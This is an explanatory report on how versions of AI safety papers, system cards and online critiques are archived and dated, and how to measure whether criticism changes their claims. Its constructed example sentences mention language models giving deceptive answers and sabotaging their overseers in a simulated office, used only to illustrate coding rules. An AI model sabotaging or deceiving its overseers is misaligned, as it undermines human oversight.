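# Did online criticism change later versions of AI safety papers?

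## How papers, blog posts and system cards are revised

AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how their makers can prevent it. Much of this work reaches readers before a journal or conference has reviewed it. Researchers upload papers to arXiv, a free online archive of scientific manuscripts, or post their findings on blogs and forums. AI companies post reports on their websites, including system cards, which accompany a new model and describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

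Criticism can follow within days of publication, and some of the documents later change. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often claims change after a public critique, meaning a dated, openly readable objection that names a specific defect in the document. Such a count would need the old wording and the date it was replaced. It would compare versions, each a dated, retrievable state of a document. arXiv keeps every version, but an ordinary website keeps only the current one, which allows silent edits, meaning changes made without a notice, a changelog entry or a new version number.

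### arXiv

A new paper on arXiv receives a permanent identifier. Its first public version is v1, and each replacement raises the number by one. Authors cannot remove a version once it is public, according to arXiv's help page *Submission Version Availability*. The paper's usual link opens the newest version. Readers can open an older one by adding its version number to the identifier or by choosing it from the dated submission history on the abstract page.

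On arXiv, authors must create a new version to correct even a typo in the abstract. *To replace an article* explains that a change under the old version number would also carry the old date, which would let authors backdate corrections. Authors can change only the journal reference, report number and DOI (a permanent identifier for the published article) without creating a new version, so changing a claim always requires one.

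The date in arXiv's submission history is when the author submitted the paper, and readers see it later. Under the timetable in *Availability of submissions*, a paper submitted at 15:00 US Eastern time on a Friday appears at 20:00 on Monday, and moderators may hold it for longer. This delay makes it harder to tell whether a critique prompted a revision when the two fall close together. If a second version is stamped Friday and appears on Monday, an objection posted on Saturday seems to have come first, but it probably did not prompt the revision. It still could have, because authors can pull back a paper that arXiv has not yet announced, edit it and resubmit it, and edits within one submission day produce no new stamp. arXiv counts Friday 14:00 to Monday 14:00 as one day. Time zones can also confuse the order, because the submission history uses UTC while social media sites usually show the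 reader's local time.

Reasons for a change belong in the comments field, a short line of free text below the abstract. The field is optional, but arXiv urges authors to fill it in and warns that readers "will generally assume the worst" if they do not. In *Title and Abstract Fields*, arXiv asks for both the nature and the severity of the changes. One of its model entries is "Revised argument in section 3, results unchanged". The comment on v3 replaces the comment on v2 unless the author copies the old text across, so anyone tracing a paper's changes has to open the page of each version. An empty comments field is no evidence that the changes were small.

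arXiv also sends subscribers a daily email that lists new and replaced papers. Revisions after the fifth version do not appear in it, a policy meant to cut noise, and from that point authors may replace a paper at most once a week. A sixth version can thus alter the headline claim (the result in the title, abstract or launch announcement, which most readers take away) without any subscriber hearing of it. That is not a silent edit, since the new number and date are there for anyone who looks. It is merely easy to miss.

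Most arXiv papers have two abstracts, one that the author types into the submission form and one in the PDF. The form accepts no more than 1,920 characters, so authors with a longer abstract must shorten it for the listing. Comparing the listing abstract of v1 with the PDF abstract of v3 can therefore turn up differences that don't come from a revision.

To compare the exact wording of two versions of an arXiv paper, the source files are better than the PDF. About 90% of submissions arrive in TeX, a typesetting language written as plain text, according to arXiv's page on *accessible HTML*. Readers can download those files through the "Other formats" link described in *Viewing an article* and use a standard comparison program to mark every altered line. This doesn't work for papers uploaded as finished PDFs, because arXiv offers those only as PDF. In either case, the date printed under a paper's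 title is a poor guide to when the text changed. Some authors use a command that inserts the current day, so the printed date can change when arXiv occasionally rebuilds its PDFs, even if the text stays the same, as *TeX Submissions* explains.

A higher version number does not always mean a correction. arXiv lets authors use versions for translations, short and long editions, and yearly updates of a survey. It also tells authors who split a long paper in two to replace the original with one half and post the other under a new identifier, so a result that disappears between v1 and v2 may have moved to another paper. Titles can also change. Lin, Yu and colleagues cite a preprint on segmenting rectal cancer in medical images that had a different title in each of its four versions.

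Withdrawal is the most drastic step authors can take on arXiv. According to *Withdrawing an article*, it creates a new version with no paper attached, which becomes the default view and shows the stated reason. Every earlier version stays readable, under a banner announcing the withdrawal. arXiv does not let authors withdraw a paper just because it is being updated or has appeared in a journal. Because the reasons are public, researchers can study them in bulk. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn papers with their retraction comments.

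Other sites copy arXiv's listings and sometimes show outdated versions. In *How to update paper metadata with the latest version* (2026), an author complained that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and papers, still showed the title and abstract of v1 about two weeks after v5 had replaced both on arXiv. A critic who reads an outdated copy may attack a claim the authors have already dropped.

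### Conference papers

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the largest of these run their reviewing on the website OpenReview. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (Kuznetsov, Afzal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. Authors submit an anonymous manuscript, typically three to five reviewers assess it, and the authors respond. If the organisers accept the paper, the authors prepare the camera-ready, the final text for publication. If not, they often rework it for another conference, sometimes with notes that list the changes.

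On OpenReview, the camera-ready version replaces the submission on the paper's page. A "show revisions" link opens the earlier versions, according to OpenReview's *How to view Camera-Ready Revisions*. The contents of this history vary by conference because each conference's organisers decide when revisions open and close, which papers qualify and which fields authors may edit.

ICLR is the most open of the three leading machine learning conferences. It publishes the reviews for its 2027 edition on October 29, 2026, and authors may upload revised papers until November 11. Software then compares each revision with the original submission. During those two weeks anyone with an account can comment, though outsiders must sign their names, so a paper's page can show a dated public critique and the authors' reply. ICLR keeps rejected papers online with their reviews, as well as papers withdrawn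 after the deadline.

ICML doesn't let authors upload a revised paper while they are answering reviewers. For accepted papers, it publishes the original submission and the camera-ready version, along with the reviews and discussion. It doesn't publish rejected papers or reviewers' objections to them. NeurIPS also barred revisions before the camera-ready version in its 2025 rules. In its 2024 *Camera Ready* guidance, NeurIPS told authors to make the changes they had promised reviewers but to avoid substantial new material, with 10% as a rule of thumb.

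Because of these rules, the conference paper often differs from the latest arXiv version. The conference text is final after a fixed date, but authors can replace the arXiv text for years. NeurIPS allows nine pages of main text at submission and ten in the camera-ready, while arXiv sets no such limit. At ICML, authors may revise again after the conference, for instance in response to what they heard there, and the proceedings publish that last text. An ICML paper can therefore exist in five different versions: an arXiv v1, an anonymous submission, a camera-ready, a post-conference revision and an arXiv v2.

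Some authors never update a preprint to match the published version. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, traced 141,961 computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017 and found that 11% had been published under a different title and with other changes, in some cases with no update on arXiv. Their sample predates the current AI safety literature, but there is no obvious reason for the practice to have stopped. A new arXiv version can also contain no substantive changes. For example, the visualisation conference IEEE VIS instructs authors to add a copyright notice to their preprint after acceptance, which creates a new version.

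It is hard to tell what caused a change in the camera-ready version of a paper, because reviewers have already read the paper and some have demanded alterations. The Association for Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence told authors in its *Instructions for the OpenReview camera-ready submission* for 2026 that in several cases the meta-reviewer, who oversees the reviews of a paper, had asked for specific changes. A critic on social media may have made the same point as a reviewer in the same month. Where the reviews are public, readers can at least check whether a reviewer asked for the change.

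### Web pages and company PDFs

An ordinary web page has no submission history. Its owner can change the text at any time without updating the date at the top. A company can also replace a PDF on its website without changing the address, so existing links from critics and journalists then open the new version.

Outsiders can reconstruct part of a document's revision history from saved copies. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, runs the Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages with the date and time of each capture, and anyone can ask it to save a page. If a copy from March 3 has the old sentence and one from March 19 has the new one, the edit happened in between, and a critique from March 10 may have come before or after it. Captures of obscure pages can be months apart. Saving an announcement does not necessarily save the PDF it links to, and some site owners block the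 archive. Files that readers downloaded at launch can fill some gaps. A PDF usually also contains its creation and modification dates, though these are easy to alter.

A changelog is a dated list of changes that the publisher maintains. Unlike an archive, it can explain why a change was made. Some companies include one in their system cards. Publishers choose what to list, so careful readers compare the changelog with archived copies to find silent edits, which are changes the publisher made but didn't list.

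Code repositories keep better records of changes. Many research teams publish their data and analysis code on GitHub, a hosting site built on git, which stores each change with a date, an author and a short message. Some blog posts are also kept there. ICLR ran a blog post track in which authors submitted their text as a proposed change to a shared repository. In *A more open process*, the ICLR organisers asked reviewers not to look at the git history because it might reveal who had written the post. Git takes its dates from the author's own computer, and a repository's owner can rewrite or delete its history. Even so, a corrected data file often shows when a team knew about an error, which may be some time before the paper changed.

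### Where critics publish, and how to date them

The date of a critique matters as much as the date of the paper, but most critics write in places where they can edit or delete their words. The first objections often appear on X, where each post has an ID number that encodes the time of posting, so the order of two posts is rarely in doubt. Paying subscribers can edit a post for a short time after publishing it, but readers can still see the earlier wording. Deletion is a larger problem because it removes the post but leaves the replies.

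Longer critiques tend to appear on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, or on Substack, a newsletter platform. Writers on both can edit a post years later without changing the publication date shown at the top. Careful writers mark additions with "Edit" and a date, but they don't have to. A critic who adds an objection after a revision has fixed the problem can unintentionally appear to have predicted the fix. On Substack, readers can check a post against the email sent to subscribers on the first day, which keeps the original wording.

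alphaXiv and PubPeer attach comments to individual papers. alphaXiv covers arXiv papers, and PubPeer covers published research more broadly. PubPeer lets critics stay anonymous, and moderators screen comments before they appear, so a comment can be posted after a delay. On either site, a remark about "the second table" may refer to a table that is no longer in the newest version.

Critics who want a permanent record can post a "Comment on" paper to arXiv. Under arXiv's *Policies for specific content types*, each author may post one such comment per paper and must add later points as new versions of it, so the critique has dated, numbered versions like the paper it criticizes. Few critics do this for a week-old result. For other criticism, the best evidence is an archived copy from the day the critique appeared, but often nobody made one.

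| Kind of document | Do old versions survive? | Do changes carry dates? | Do readers learn the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv paper | Yes, even after withdrawal | Yes, by time of submission | Sometimes, in the optional comments field; a withdrawal requires one |
| Conference paper on OpenReview | Usually, but rejected papers depend on the conference | Yes | Often indirectly, through public reviews and replies |
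| Blog post or company web page | Only in web archives | Rarely; captures give a range | Only if the author adds a note |
| System card or other company PDF | Only in web archives and readers' own copies | If the publisher keeps a changelog | If the changelog gives them |
| Code repository | Yes, unless the owner rewrites or deletes it | Yes, though authors can set the date | Often, in a brief message |
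| Critique on X | Edited wording yes, deleted posts no | Yes | Rarely |
| Critique on LessWrong or Substack | Not reliably; archives and emailed copies help | The first publication does, later edits often do not | If the author marks the edit |

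## Telling a changed claim from an added caveat or an unchanged abstract

Comparing versions of a paper shows only that the wording differs. Someone still has to decide whether its claims changed, because many edits fix grammar, move a table or add pages of material without changing the main result. The three outcomes that matter here are a changed claim, an added caveat and an unchanged abstract.

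A *substantive claim change* means that a later version withdraws a headline claim or alters its number, direction, scope, cause or certainty. An *added caveat* means that a later version keeps the headline claim and adds a limitation, a disclosure or further analysis. An *unchanged abstract* means that the abstract makes the same claims in the first and latest versions, even if its wording or the body of the paper changed.

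These categories can overlap, because authors who add a limitation in the body often leave the abstract alone. To count each document once, a coder (the person who assigns the labels) uses "changed claim" if any claim changed, "added caveat" if a caveat was added but no claim changed, and "unchanged abstract" only if neither happened. The coder also records separately whether the abstract changed, since a caveat there reaches far more readers than one in the body.

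### The five parts of a claim

The table starts from an invented headline claim, "Safety training cut deceptive answers by 40% in large language models." Each row gives an invented later version of that sentence.

| Part altered | Later version (constructed) | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "Safety training cut deceptive answers by 15% in large language models." | The effect is smaller |
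| Direction | "Safety training raised deceptive answers by 40% in large language models." | The effect reverses |
| Scope | "Safety training cut deceptive answers by 40% in two small language models." | The claim covers fewer systems |
| Cause | "Large language models with safety training gave 40% fewer deceptive answers." | Something else about those models could explain the gap |
| Certainty | "Safety training may have cut deceptive answers by 40% in large language models." | The authors no longer vouch for the effect |
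| None | "In large language models, deceptive answers fell by 40% because of safety training." | Only the wording differs |

Changes in numbers need a threshold, or every rounding fix would count as a changed claim. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020) classified a change in a result as important if an effect estimate moved by at least 10% of its initial value, or if the p-value, a measure of how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, crossed 0.05. AI safety papers often report success rates, and when these are near 100%, the 10% rule can miss large changes in the failure rate. If a monitoring system catches 91% of attacks in the second version instead of 99%, the success rate has fallen by only 8%, but the share of missed attacks has risen ninefold. So a coder should apply the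 10% rule to the failure rate as well. Even a small change in a number alters the claim if it crosses a comparison in the headline, such as human performance.

Researchers disagree about whether adding or removing a hedge changes a claim. In *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) graded edits to biomedical abstracts from 1 to 3. Grade 1 edits slightly alter, soften or strengthen a main conclusion, grade 2 edits make a discrete change to one, and grade 3 edits contradict the earlier version. They treated abstracts with only grade 1 edits as having minor changes. Oikonomidi and colleagues counted a conclusion as changed whenever it went from expressing no uncertainty to expressing some, or the reverse. This report follows the second, stricter rule because someone deciding whether to rely on safety training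 would treat "cut" and "may have cut" differently. This rule will count more claim changes than the Brierley scale would, but recording which of the five parts changed lets anyone redo the count without changes in hedging.

A caveat is harder to tell from a change of scope or certainty when the new sentence is in the abstract. Suppose a revised abstract keeps "Safety training cut deceptive answers by 40%" and adds "We tested 200 questions." That is a caveat, since the result stands as stated. If it instead adds "The effect disappeared on a second set of questions", the claim has changed, even though the original sentence is intact. A practical test is whether a careful reader of the abstract alone would now state the main result differently.

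### Comparing the versions

The comparison needs the first version, the last version that was public before the critique, and every later one. If a critic read v2, the edits between v1 and v2 cannot be a response to that critic, and the claim to track is the one in v2. *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19* similarly checked medical journals' citations using the preprint version that existed when each citing article first appeared online.

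The coder writes down the headline claim in its five parts before opening the later versions, because someone who already knows how the paper changed may describe the old claim in a way that makes the change look larger or smaller. Coders should also not know which documents drew famous critiques, and hiding the version numbers helps. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) took similar precautions in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, where two annotators labelled uses of "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. They saw the uses in shuffled order with the sources hidden.

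The coder then compares the title, the abstract, the figures, the limitations section and arXiv's comments field. Figures need a separate check because text comparison skips them. Klein, Farb and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions*, compared the titles, abstracts and bodies of thousands of papers but ignored the contents of images. Brierley and colleagues had people sort figures into four groups: no change, panels rearranged, content added and content removed.

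The main task in comparing the text is to align sentences, matching each earlier sentence with its later counterpart and marking those that have none. *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing* (Tan and Lee, 2014) matched sections by title, then matched sentences by the words they shared in the same order, giving rare words more weight. *CASIMIR* (Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues, 2024) used an alignment program whose developers reported 99% accuracy, but a hand check of a sample of its own papers found 89.7%. At that rate about one pair in ten is wrong, so a person has to confirm the matches, at least for the abstract and conclusion.

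The next step is to list every changed number with its old value, new value and location. Standard tools are weak at this. Tan and Lee removed all mathematical notation, and Jourdan and colleagues replaced equations, figures and tables with placeholder tags. Most results in an AI paper are in tables, so a comparison built that way could miss a corrected result. The list also makes it easier to notice when a table has a corrected figure but the abstract still has the old one.

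A comparison of two versions of a paper should use the same kind of file for both. *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials Science Literature* (2025) compared what AI tools extracted from the arXiv and publisher copies of the same papers. The results differed unexpectedly, mostly because the copies presented the text differently. Comparing an arXiv PDF with a conference PDF can therefore produce apparent edits that nobody made.

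Two people should assign the labels independently and report how well they agreed. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of documents on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. Suppose they code 40 documents and agree on 32, so pₒ is 0.80. One coder finds 10 claim changes, 18 caveats and 12 unchanged abstracts, and the other finds 8, 20 and 12. Then pₑ = (10×8 + 18×20 + 12×12) / 40² = 0.365, and kappa is 0.435/0.635, or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

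Kappa behaves oddly when one label is rare, as claim changes may well be. If two coders each find claim changes in two of 40 documents, but not the same two, they agree on 36 documents, or 90%, and kappa is −0.05. Raw agreement is high even though the coders did not agree on a single claim change. With small samples it is best to publish both figures along with the disputed cases.

Training helps coders agree. In *Re3* (Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2024), six master's students labelled the edits in 314 revised papers, with three students on each paper. After 15 hours of training over three days, they still disagreed too much about the purpose of edits, so they discussed their mistakes and relabelled the practice papers. On the real data, they scored 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that works for more than two coders.

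### Similarity scores

Software can also reduce the difference between two texts to a single number. Python's *difflib*, a module supplied with the programming language Python, computes

ratio = 2M / T

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts. The program finds the longest run of characters that the texts share, repeats the search in the text to the left and right of that run, and adds up the lengths. Identical texts score 1 and texts with nothing in common score 0. For "abcd" and "bcde" the shared run is "bcd", so M is 3, T is 8 and the ratio is 0.75.

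In a constructed example, a paper contains the 69-character sentence "The monitor caught 81% of the attacks and human reviewers caught 62%." The authors find an error and change 81% to 31%. This reverses the claim, because the monitor now does worse than the human reviewers. Only one character has changed, so M (matching characters) is 68, T (total characters in both versions) is 138, and the ratio, 2M/T, is 0.986.

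Now suppose that the numbers were right and a later version only rewords the sentence as "Human reviewers detected 62% of the attacks, while the monitor detected 81%." The claim is the same. The longest shared run is "% of the attacks", at 16 characters, and the program finds only 10 more matching characters in total on either side of it. M is 26, T is 69 + 76 = 145 and the ratio is 0.359. The digits contribute nothing because the two numbers have swapped places and the program only matches text that comes in the same order.

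Python's documentation gives a rule of thumb that a ratio above 0.6 means a close match. Using that threshold to detect changed claims would misclassify both sentences. The problem is worse in longer texts. In an abstract at arXiv's limit of 1,920 characters, changing a single digit gives a ratio of 0.9995.

The ratio can depend on which text goes first. Comparing "tide" with "diet" gives 0.25, but comparing "diet" with "tide" gives 0.5, so the earlier version should always go first. For texts of 200 characters or more, the program also ignores any character whose repeats make up more than 1% of the text when it looks for matches. This makes sense for computer code compared line by line, but in an English abstract the rule excludes most common letters. Setting the option `autojunk` to `False` turns it off.

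Brierley and colleagues tested the ratio on 184 pairs of abstracts that people had also graded. It separated abstracts with minor changes from those with none, but it did not reliably separate major changes from minor ones. A score built from Microsoft Word's tracked changes did somewhat better. Some abstracts with major changes had very few altered characters, while some with no change in meaning had been extensively rearranged. The paper's methods section defines the ratio so that 1 means identical, but in its results a score near 1 marks a heavily rewritten abstract.

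A ratio of exactly 1 proves that the wording is identical, but anything lower is a reason to read both texts.

### What research on revisions offers

Tan and Lee studied whether authors make their statements stronger or weaker when they revise. They paired sentences from the first and final versions of papers submitted to arXiv in 2011, and paid crowd workers to judge 500 pairs from abstracts and introductions, with nine workers on each. They asked the workers to mark the later sentence as stronger if it raised the degree of something ("better" becoming "best"), added evidence, or made the work sound more impressive. At least five of the nine agreed on 386 pairs, judging 194 stronger, 93 weaker and 99 neither.

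Those figures suggest that authors strengthen their claims about twice as often as they weaken them, but the labels are not very reliable. Agreement across the 500 pairs was 0.242 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, which Tan and Lee call fair. The study deliberately used non-expert workers, who tended to see a longer or more specific sentence as a stronger one. Most workers called a mathematical result stronger after it gained a condition that made it hold in fewer cases. Most also chose stronger when "experiments" became "one experimental data set". Narrowing a claim's scope is one of the most likely responses to a critique of an AI safety result, so coders should know the field and read added conditions as restrictions.

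Other researchers sort edits by purpose. Jourdan and colleagues built CASIMIR, a collection of 15,646 OpenReview articles with 5.2 million individual edits, and used a classifier to label each edit. It labelled 42% as content, 23% as grammar and typing errors, 20% as format and 15% as language, meaning style and readability. The classifier was right about 81% of the time in a manual check of sentences from six pairs of versions. Content edits were more common towards the end of papers, which the researchers attribute to authors adding results, appendices and longer limitations sections. So added caveats are likely to appear far from the abstract.

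The content label is much too broad to identify changed claims. Its definition, "Update large amount of scientific content, add or delete major fact", covers both a new appendix and a withdrawn result. Re3's taxonomy comes closer because it separates edits to claims from edits to facts or evidence, and both from edits to grammar and clarity. On average, authors in that collection edited 18% of the sentences in a paper and changed facts, evidence or claims in 11%. Heavily edited papers often had little change in content, and Ruan and colleagues suspect that their authors were mainly repairing the language.

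Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) review this field in *Making Revisions Understandable* and trace its basic distinction, between edits that preserve meaning and edits that change it, to studies of writing from around 1980. They describe a common set of purposes for edits in which "verification" includes both correcting a factual error and adding a citation, so a corrected headline number and a new reference get the same label. They also say that language models can now label edits without special training, but that their output can be inconsistent and hard to reproduce.

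*From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) measures how much papers changed between submission and the camera-ready version at EMNLP 2025, a language processing conference. It uses word counts and edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another), which have the same weakness as the ratio above. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system that helps researchers write manuscripts, checks the meaning of edits instead. When a revision adds a metric, a comparison or an interpretation, the system has to reclassify the claims involved. A revision fails if it removes an uncertainty label without approval, alters the meaning of a result or turns an assumption into a fact. The system is for authors checking their own drafts, but outsiders can use the same conditions as a checklist.

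### Hard cases

A caveat that appears only in an appendix still counts as an added caveat, and the abstract is recorded as unchanged. Its location matters because people who read only the abstract and introduction won't see it. A study of abstracts alone would miss it too. Brierley and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet established whether major changes in a paper always show up in its abstract.

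Sometimes authors narrow the title but leave the abstract unchanged. In a constructed example, "Language models sabotage their overseers" becomes "Language models can sabotage their overseers in a simulated office", but the abstract still says "We show that language models sabotage their overseers." The title is part of the headline claim, so this is a claim change, in both scope and certainty. The coder should also record that the abstract contradicts the new title. Treating the paper as fully corrected would be too generous, since search engines and other sites show the abstract too.

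A new model can change a paper's headline number without the authors taking anything back. Suppose v1 says "The best model completes 30% of our tasks" and v2 says "The best model completes 45% of our tasks", because a company released a better model in between. The coder looks up the old model in the tables of both versions. If its score is still 30%, the new figure is further analysis, and the paper goes under added caveat. If its score has dropped to 22%, the authors have also revised the original result, and that is a claim change. But if the headline says that no model can do something and a new model does it, the claim has reversed, even if it was true when the authors wrote it.

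A new experiment that supports the original claim also counts as an added caveat, because the definition includes further analysis. "Caveat" is a poor name for an addition that makes the paper more convincing, so the coder should note whether new material supports the claim or qualifies it. Authors who answer a critic by running the missing test and finding the same result have responded in substance, though their abstract may not change. If they also extend the abstract's claim to the newly tested systems, its scope has widened and the paper is coded as a claim change.

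Claims can also grow stronger. "Our results suggest that monitoring catches most attacks" may become "Monitoring catches most attacks". The certainty has changed, so under the definition this is a substantive claim change, just as a retreat would be. Most people who ask whether criticism changed a paper have a retreat in mind, but the figures from Tan and Lee suggest that strengthening is common, even allowing for their workers' bias towards longer sentences. Each claim change therefore needs to be labelled as weaker, stronger, mixed or withdrawn. Otherwise, a paper whose authors strengthened a claim after a critique would count the same as one whose authors conceded the point.

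## How much papers change without public criticism

A paper can change after a public critique without changing because of it, so any count of criticised papers that changed should be compared with how often papers change anyway. The available studies don't measure that rate exactly, because none of them excluded papers that had drawn criticism. Their figures therefore include any changes that critics caused, though these are probably a small share. Oikonomidi and colleagues compared 66 COVID-19 preprints with the journal articles they became. More than half of the papers changed their results or conclusions, even though 92% of the preprints had no comments on PubPeer. Critics may have written elsewhere.

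### Second versions

The simplest base rate is the share of papers with more than one version. Lin and colleagues found that 39.5% of published computer science preprints on arXiv had more than one, compared with 27.0% of unpublished ones. They collected their data in July 2019 on papers first posted between 2008 and 2017, so every paper had been online for at least 18 months. They suggest the gap exists because authors often upload the text a journal or conference accepted, and because repeated revision may improve a paper and so help it get published. About 1% of papers in each group had more than five versions.

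The 39.5% is probably too high for published papers in general. Lin and colleagues left out papers that appeared under a new title and papers whose authors did not update arXiv after publication. Both groups probably include many papers with only one version.

Zamaraeva and colleagues collected language processing papers posted to arXiv between January and September 2026. Of the 1,821 papers in their final sample, 807 (44%) had at least two versions. The median body text of these revised papers grew from 6,750 words in the first version to 7,572 in the latest.

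The sample leans towards revised papers, so the 44% does not show that authors revise more than they did in 2017. It contains only papers whose comments field named one of the main language-processing conferences (the ACL family), as in "Accepted to ACL 2026". Authors who posted a preprint before acceptance can add such a line only by creating a new version. But the newest papers had been online for only a few weeks, which lowers the figure.

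The rate was lower for medical preprints early in the pandemic. Oikonomidi and colleagues tracked 338 preprints on COVID-19 treatments and prevention, and 27% had more than one version, though some were also only weeks old. Across these samples, about a quarter to a half of papers have a second version, so a v2 is weak evidence that a critic had any effect.

### Changed results and conclusions

Changes between preprint versions are the closest comparison for changes between v1 and v2 of an arXiv paper. In a sample of 338 preprints, Oikonomidi and colleagues compared the first and latest versions of the 91 that had more than one. Results changed in 25% of the 91, and the abstract's conclusion changed in 20%, or about 5% of all 338. The 5% is the baseline for a count that includes papers with only one version, and the 20% is the baseline for a count of revised papers only.

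Many of these changes did not correct a mistake. A third of the changes in results, counting both preprint revisions and journal articles, came with a change in sample size. For example, the first preprint of the ELACOI trial covered 44 patients, and 24% of those who took the antiviral drug lopinavir/ritonavir had adverse events. A revision three weeks later covered 86 patients, and the figure was 35%. The first results were not labeled preliminary, so a reader could easily have mistaken the new data for a correction.

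Other studies compare preprints with journal articles. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, started with 152 trial preprints from 2021, of which journals had published 119 by October 2022. Sterian, Samra and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the preprints*, started with 76 preprints from the first months of the 2022 mpox outbreak, of which journals had published 60 by July 2024. Brierley and colleagues sampled preprints from bioRxiv and medRxiv, the preprint servers for biology and medicine, that journals had published by the end of April 2020. About half were on COVID-19.

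| Study | Pairs | Broad count of changes | Narrow count of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brierley and colleagues | 184 | 70% of abstracts had an edit affecting a main conclusion, however slightly | 12% had a discrete change in a main conclusion, and 0.5% contradicted one |
| Oikonomidi and colleagues | 66 | 55% changed a result or the abstract's conclusion | 29% changed the abstract's conclusion, including its hedging |
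| Bai and colleagues | 119 | 55% differed in outcomes, analyses, sample size, results or conclusion | 1.7% switched between finding a benefit and finding none |
| Sterian and colleagues | 60 | 53% changed a numerical result | 5% reversed a main conclusion |

The broad counts are all above half, while the narrow ones range from 0.5% to 29%. Most of that spread comes from what the researchers counted as a change. Bai and colleagues counted a conclusion as changed only if the authors went from finding that a treatment worked to finding that it didn't, or the reverse. Oikonomidi and colleagues also counted added or removed hedges. The most common change they saw in any comparison was a hedge added to a positive conclusion, which made up 12 of 40 changed conclusions, and Bai and colleagues would not have counted any of those 12.

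The broad counts also include many trivial edits. Bai and colleagues counted a result as different if any number in it differed by more than rounding, and 28% of trials had such a difference in their main outcome. But where trials reported the effect as an odds ratio, the journal figure typically differed from the preprint's by only 1%. Sterian and colleagues judged 22 of the 32 changes they found in numerical results to be minor, such as a protein similarity that went from 92.68% to 93.5%.

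The amount of change found also depends on which versions are compared. Klein and colleagues found that text "generally changed very little" between arXiv and the journal in a sample of about 12,200 papers, mostly in physics and mathematics and almost all published by Elsevier. Their main comparison used the latest arXiv version, so it missed any changes already made on arXiv. Oikonomidi and colleagues found that 29% of abstract conclusions changed between the first preprint version and the journal article. Between the latest preprint version and the article, 17% changed, though that figure is based on only 18 papers.

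Some conclusions reversed for ordinary reasons. In one of Bai and colleagues' two cases, a trial's result went from no benefit to a benefit after the statistical method changed. In the other, a preprint reported a benefit but was withdrawn because of errors in the analysis, and the journal article reported no benefit. One of the mpox preprints reported that 69% of respondents intended to reduce their number of sexual partners and 78% intended to have less sex. The published article gave 31% and 22%. For each question, the preprint and published figures add up to 100%, which suggests that someone had read the answers the wrong way round. If somebody had posted an objection shortly before any of these reversals, the change would have looked like a response to it.

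All four studies cover only papers that were published in a journal. Bai and colleagues found that trials with a high risk of bias were less likely to be published in one, so the papers most in need of correction are probably underrepresented.

### Attention and edits

If critics often prompted revisions, papers that attract more attention should change more. Brierley and colleagues found only a weak pattern of this kind in their 184 pairs. They compared how heavily each abstract had been rewritten with the number of tweets, preprint server comments and citations the paper received. The correlations were between 0.13 and 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two measures rank the papers identically.

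They then adjusted for whether the paper was about COVID-19, how long it had been online and how long the journal took to publish it. After that, tweets, comments and citations no longer had a detectable link with how much human readers judged the conclusions to have changed. Several other links remained. Preprints whose figures the authors later rearranged had received tweets at almost three times the rate of those whose figures stayed the same. Preprints whose abstract wording changed most had received citations at about four times the rate of preprints with unchanged abstracts, and comments at about ten times the rate. The 95% confidence interval for comments ran from 1.2 to 98 times, and only 28 of the 184 preprints had any comments, so the size of that difference is close to unknown.

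Even a strong correlation would not show that comments caused edits. The pandemic is one alternative explanation. Papers on COVID-19 drew far more tweets, and 17.2% of them had a discrete change in a main conclusion, compared with 7.2% of other papers. Peer review is another, since journals were requesting changes while readers were commenting, and few of those journals published their reviews. The measures of attention are also crude, because tweet counts include automated posts from the servers' own accounts and comment counts include praise. Brierley and colleagues did not match individual comments to edits, and they doubt that most comments work as peer review.

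### What reviewers achieve

Conference and journal reviewers have more power over authors than online critics do, because they can recommend rejection. How often they get papers changed suggests what online critics could achieve under favourable conditions. For *ARIES*, D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues (2023) took 42 reviews of computer science papers from OpenReview and extracted 196 comments with requests that an edit could satisfy. An expert then compared each paper before and after review, using the authors' replies, and marked which edits answered which comment.

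| What happened to the comment | Share of 196 comments |
|---|---|
| Authors edited the text | 43% |
| Authors changed the paper in a way the software missed, such as redrawing a figure | 7% |
| Authors answered only in their reply to the reviewer | 28% |
| Authors did not address it | 22% |

Authors addressed 78% of the comments but changed the paper for only half of them. Even that is somewhat high, because D'Arcy and colleagues left out papers that had no revised version after the reviews. Two judges looked at the edits made in response to the 85 comments in the first row and found that 68% did what the reviewer had asked. The rest met the spirit of the request or argued against it. For example, when one reviewer asked whether a paper used too much of its data for training, the authors added a sentence saying that their split was standard.

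*ARIES* also tested how well an expert could link comments to edits without seeing the authors' replies. The expert found 77% of the true links, but about a third of the proposed links were wrong. Someone with only a critique and two versions of a paper is in roughly the same position.

In *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (2021), Stephen examined 40 papers from three journals in psychology, public health and research integrity, and 1,430 comments from their reviewers and editors. Authors changed the manuscript in response to 81.8% of the comments that called for a response, well above the half in *ARIES*. Journal reviewers can send a paper back several times, which may explain part of the gap. The 81.8% also includes requests to fix typos.

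Authors' willingness to make changes depended heavily on the request:

| Request | Comments | Share that led to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss limitations | 37 | 97.3% |
| Reword a passage | 113 | 93.8% |
| Fix a problem with the method | 31 | 51.6% |
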